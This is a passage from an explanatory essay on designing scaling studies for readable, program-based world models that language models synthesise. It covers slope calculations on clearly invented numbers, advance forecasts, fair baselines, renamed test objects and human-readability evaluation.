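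Worlds of the same size can also differ greatly in difficulty. *Guidelines for Experimental Algorithmics in Network Analysis* (2019) discusses this problem for ordinary algorithms, whose running times can vary widely on inputs of similar size. One remedy is to plot one method's running time against another's for each input. For symbolic models, that would show whether a method is slow in general or only on worlds that are hard for every method.

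### Reading the curves

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a study of worlds with 10, 100 and 1,000 mechanisms produces these results:

| Mechanisms | Lines in the program | Tokens needed to find it | Minutes a reader needs per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 100,000 | 3 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 10 million | 5 |
| 1,000 | 10,500 | 1 billion | 8 |

Suppose also that every program has 95% held-out accuracy and that readers answer 90% of the questions correctly at every size. Without these conditions, reading time might stay low only because readers started guessing.

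Researchers usually plot such results on log-log axes, where each equal step along either axis multiplies the quantity by ten. A relationship of the form y = a × xᵇ, called a power law, becomes a straight line with slope b. To find the slope between two points, we divide the logarithm of the increase in y by the logarithm of the increase in x:

slope for program length = log(10,500 / 120) / log(1,000 / 10) = 1.94 / 2 = 0.97

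A slope near 1 means that doubling the number of mechanisms roughly doubles the size of the program, as we would expect if each mechanism interacts with only a few others. The slope for tokens is 2, so doubling the mechanisms quadruples the number of tokens the search uses. The slope for reading time is about 0.21, so doubling the mechanisms adds about 16% to the time a question takes.

Search looks like the main obstacle, but to confirm that we need to know how much money and time people have, as well as the slopes. If a million tokens cost $5, finding the three programs costs $0.50, $50 and $5,000. A budget of $50,000 would then cover a world of about 3,200 mechanisms. Readers who can spend up to 15 minutes on a question can manage about 19,000 mechanisms, so the search budget runs out first.

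The answer depends on the limits. If tokens became a hundred times cheaper, the budget would cover about 32,000 mechanisms, and reading time would become the tighter limit. If a reader had to answer within six minutes, the largest usable world would have only about 240 mechanisms, whatever tokens cost.

### Why the forecast has to come first

Two curves fit all three reading times in the example to within 20 seconds. One is the power law, and the other adds 2.5 minutes each time the number of mechanisms grows tenfold. For 10,000 mechanisms, the power law predicts about 13 minutes per question and the other curve about 10. For a million mechanisms, they predict 35 and 15 minutes.

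Researchers can publish a forecast, with a range, before they see the result. Otherwise, they could choose whichever curve turned out to be closer and say that the trend had continued. For example, they might predict that finding a program for 10,000 mechanisms with 95% accuracy will take between 50 and 200 billion tokens. The forecast would be wrong if the search took 500 billion tokens or never reached 95%.

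People who train opaque models already make forecasts like this. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to the errors of small neural networks for particle physics and used it to predict the errors of five larger ones, trained with up to 113 times as much computation as any in the fit. All five predictions were within 1% of the measured error. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) recorded its predictions in advance and tested them on newly released language models, with reasonable success.

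Other forecasts have failed. *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning* (2024) used fitted curves to predict the amount of computation at which one method would overtake another, and overestimated it by more than a factor of ten. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts of how many problems a model would solve were reliable only if the fit included models whose computation was within about a factor of 100 of the target model's.

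*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that a small error in the slope produces a larger error in the forecast the further the forecast extrapolates. If the true slope for tokens in the invented example were 2.2 instead of 2, the search for 10,000 mechanisms would use 1.6 times as many tokens as forecast, and the search for a million would use four times as many.

A trend can also stop holding when the program becomes too long for the language model to process at once. At 10,000 mechanisms, the program in the example would be about 98,000 lines long. If a line averages ten tokens, that is nearly a million tokens, which may exceed the model's limit. The method would then have to work on one piece of the program at a time, and measurements on the smaller programs would not have shown how well it does that.

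### A fair opponent

Researchers should compare a symbolic method with an opaque model that has the same data and computing power. The main comparisons in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* don't meet this standard, because the symbolic system was given the world's rules in writing while the neural networks had to learn them from recorded transitions. A further experiment removed that advantage by having a language model write a program from 1,000 transitions of random play and training a small neural network on the same transitions.

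| Method | Information | Correct on ordinary test cases | Correct on values ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Written rules | 100% | 100% |
| Program | 1,000 transitions | 43% | 43% |
| Neural network | 1,000 transitions | 40% | 0% |

On ordinary cases, nearly all of the program's advantage came from the written rules. On larger values, the program did far better even with equal data, presumably because a rule such as "add a quarter of the debt" applies to any amount. This is good evidence that the form of the model matters, though it comes from one small, deterministic world.

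Two other language models, both larger, did no better at writing programs from the same kind of data (33% and 43%), probably because random play rarely reached the situations that would reveal one of the rules. In a related test, a system had to identify the true rule among 108 candidates. It needed 11.2 transitions on average when it chose actions that would distinguish between the remaining candidates. With random actions, it never identified two of the five rules tested. A scaling study should therefore compare methods both on the same recorded data and with each method choosing its own actions, up to an equal number. If the study uses only recorded data, a method may do poorly because the data lacked the information it needed.

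Equal computing power is harder to define, because the language model that writes the programs has already had an enormous amount of training. One solution is to use the same language model as the opaque baseline and have it predict the next state directly.

### Fresh problems without helpful names

A language model's training data may already contain the answer to a famous problem. Aguilar Martín had GPT-5.4 mini write programs for tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and both programs were right about every recorded move without any repairs. He concludes that the model almost certainly reproduced the rules from its training data. A scaling curve from tic-tac-toe to a larger, unknown game would therefore mix the effect of the game's size with the effect of its fame.

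Using new names in a test helps prevent a system from answering from memory. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests whether language models can work out hidden rules in text games. It makes 20 versions of each task with randomly chosen names, and mixes the useful demonstrations with others that follow no pattern. It also limits the number of actions to the number needed to try every possibility, so a system that has found the rule should finish well within the limit.

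Even if the objects in a test are renamed, a language model may identify two of them as a key and a door because one disappears as the other opens. The test should therefore also include some rules that nobody would expect, like the teleportation rules that WorldCoder learned.

The researchers should also change the names in the finished program, to test whether readers are following the code or only the labels. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared language models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment, who had to predict what short functions would return. The students were right 40% of the time with the original names, 39% with meaningless names and 38% with misleading ones. The best model, a small version of DeepSeek's R1, scored 64%, 64% and 52%. Misleading names are thus a harder test than meaningless ones, at least for that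 model. The functions had fewer than 15 lines, so a reader could go through every line. Names probably matter more in a program of 10,000 lines, where the reader first has to find the right part.

### Objects, rare cases and failures

In at least one version of each test, the system should have to find the objects itself instead of being given a list. Researchers can then run the finished program twice, once on the objects the system found and once on the correct ones. If its accuracy is 70% the first time and 95% the second, most of the error comes from recognising objects, and better rules would hardly help.

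Tests also need to include rare cases deliberately, since random play can miss a rule that decides many skilled games. In an extreme example from *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, a program that only stored 10,000 transitions and copied the closest one reproduced all eight of its test runs exactly, but scored 30% on cases chosen to trigger every branch of the rules.

Choosing such cases is easy in a toy world, because the designer knows the branches. For traffic or disease, researchers could ask experts for unusual cases, or have a language model write several programs independently and look for cases where they disagree. In the toy worlds, disagreement with the majority identified every error in 30 programs, with no false alarms. Comparing programs would miss any mistake that most of them shared, as could easily happen if the same language model wrote them all.

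Finally, researchers should report every world they tried and every search they abandoned. The same paper reports its failures fairly openly, including several kinds of training that didn't carry over to new tasks. It also warns that its results come from 79 experiments, with no adjustment for that number. If each experiment tested one effect at the usual 5% threshold and none of the effects were real, about four would look significant by chance.

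### Which readers, and which questions?

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels at which researchers can evaluate interpretability:

- Application-grounded evaluation has experts do a real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients with a model's help.
- Human-grounded evaluation has ordinary people do a simpler task. They might predict what a model will output, or say what would have to change for it to output something else.
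- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a substitute measure, such as the number of rules, and involves no people.

Substitute measures such as program length are easy enough to compute at every size, but Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend them mainly for types of model that people have already tested. A shorter program could be harder to read if it introduces more concepts. In the experiment with rules about aliens' meals, one new concept slowed readers as much as five or six extra lines.

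A study could count the lines and concepts in every program and test ordinary readers on programs of three or four sizes, then bring in experts for the largest program. If the counts predict the readers' performance at those sizes, researchers can rely on them for the sizes in between. The study would need many readers, because detecting a fall in correct answers from 80% to 70% takes about 300 independent answers from each group.

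For the test with experts, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the model's explanation with one a person has written. Here, researchers could compare the learned program with a handwritten one for the same world. If traffic engineers find mistakes equally well in both, the learned program is about as readable as ordinary software. If they do badly with both, a world of that size may be too complicated to follow, in which case a better learning method wouldn't help.

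The questions should also suit the model's purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that someone at a patient's bedside has to understand a model quickly, while a scientist may have hours or days. The eight minutes per question in the invented example would be too long at the bedside, though fine for the scientist.

### What researchers could find

"Scale" can also refer to the number of separate problems a method handles. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes a system in which language models search for readable programs that reproduce how people and machines behave on reasoning problems. The system covers hundreds of problems, which is different from modelling one world with hundreds of interacting mechanisms.

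The table lists findings that would support different claims about scaling, and whether anyone has published them.

| Finding | What it would support | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Readable programs reproduce behaviour on hundreds of separate problems | Search can cover many problems | Yes: *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* |
| A system learns unfamiliar games without a list of objects | Program synthesis can work without a supplied vocabulary | Yes, for clean grids without chance: Courtis and colleagues |
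| A system learns rules that involve chance and beats another symbolic method | Randomness doesn't rule out symbolic models | Yes, in one game with objects supplied: Khan and colleagues |
| With equal data, a program copes with larger values better than a neural network | The form of the model helps, apart from any written rules | Yes, in one small world: *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* |
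| Accuracy holds steady from 10 to 1,000 interacting mechanisms | The method can handle a varied world | None known; with a small language model, accuracy fell to 15% at 16 rules |
| Search cost grows no faster than the number of mechanisms | Large symbolic models would be affordable | None known |
| A symbolic method meets a published forecast for a world ten times larger | The trend is a reliable guide to somewhat larger problems | None known; *Predict before you train* did this for opaque models |
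| Readers find missing rules as reliably in 10,000 lines as in 100 | Programs can stay readable as they grow | None known |
| Experts on a real task catch more errors with a readable model than with an equally accurate opaque one | Readability is useful in practice | No controlled study known |
| A learned program predicts real traffic from camera images as well as an opaque model does | The method works outside toy worlds | None known |
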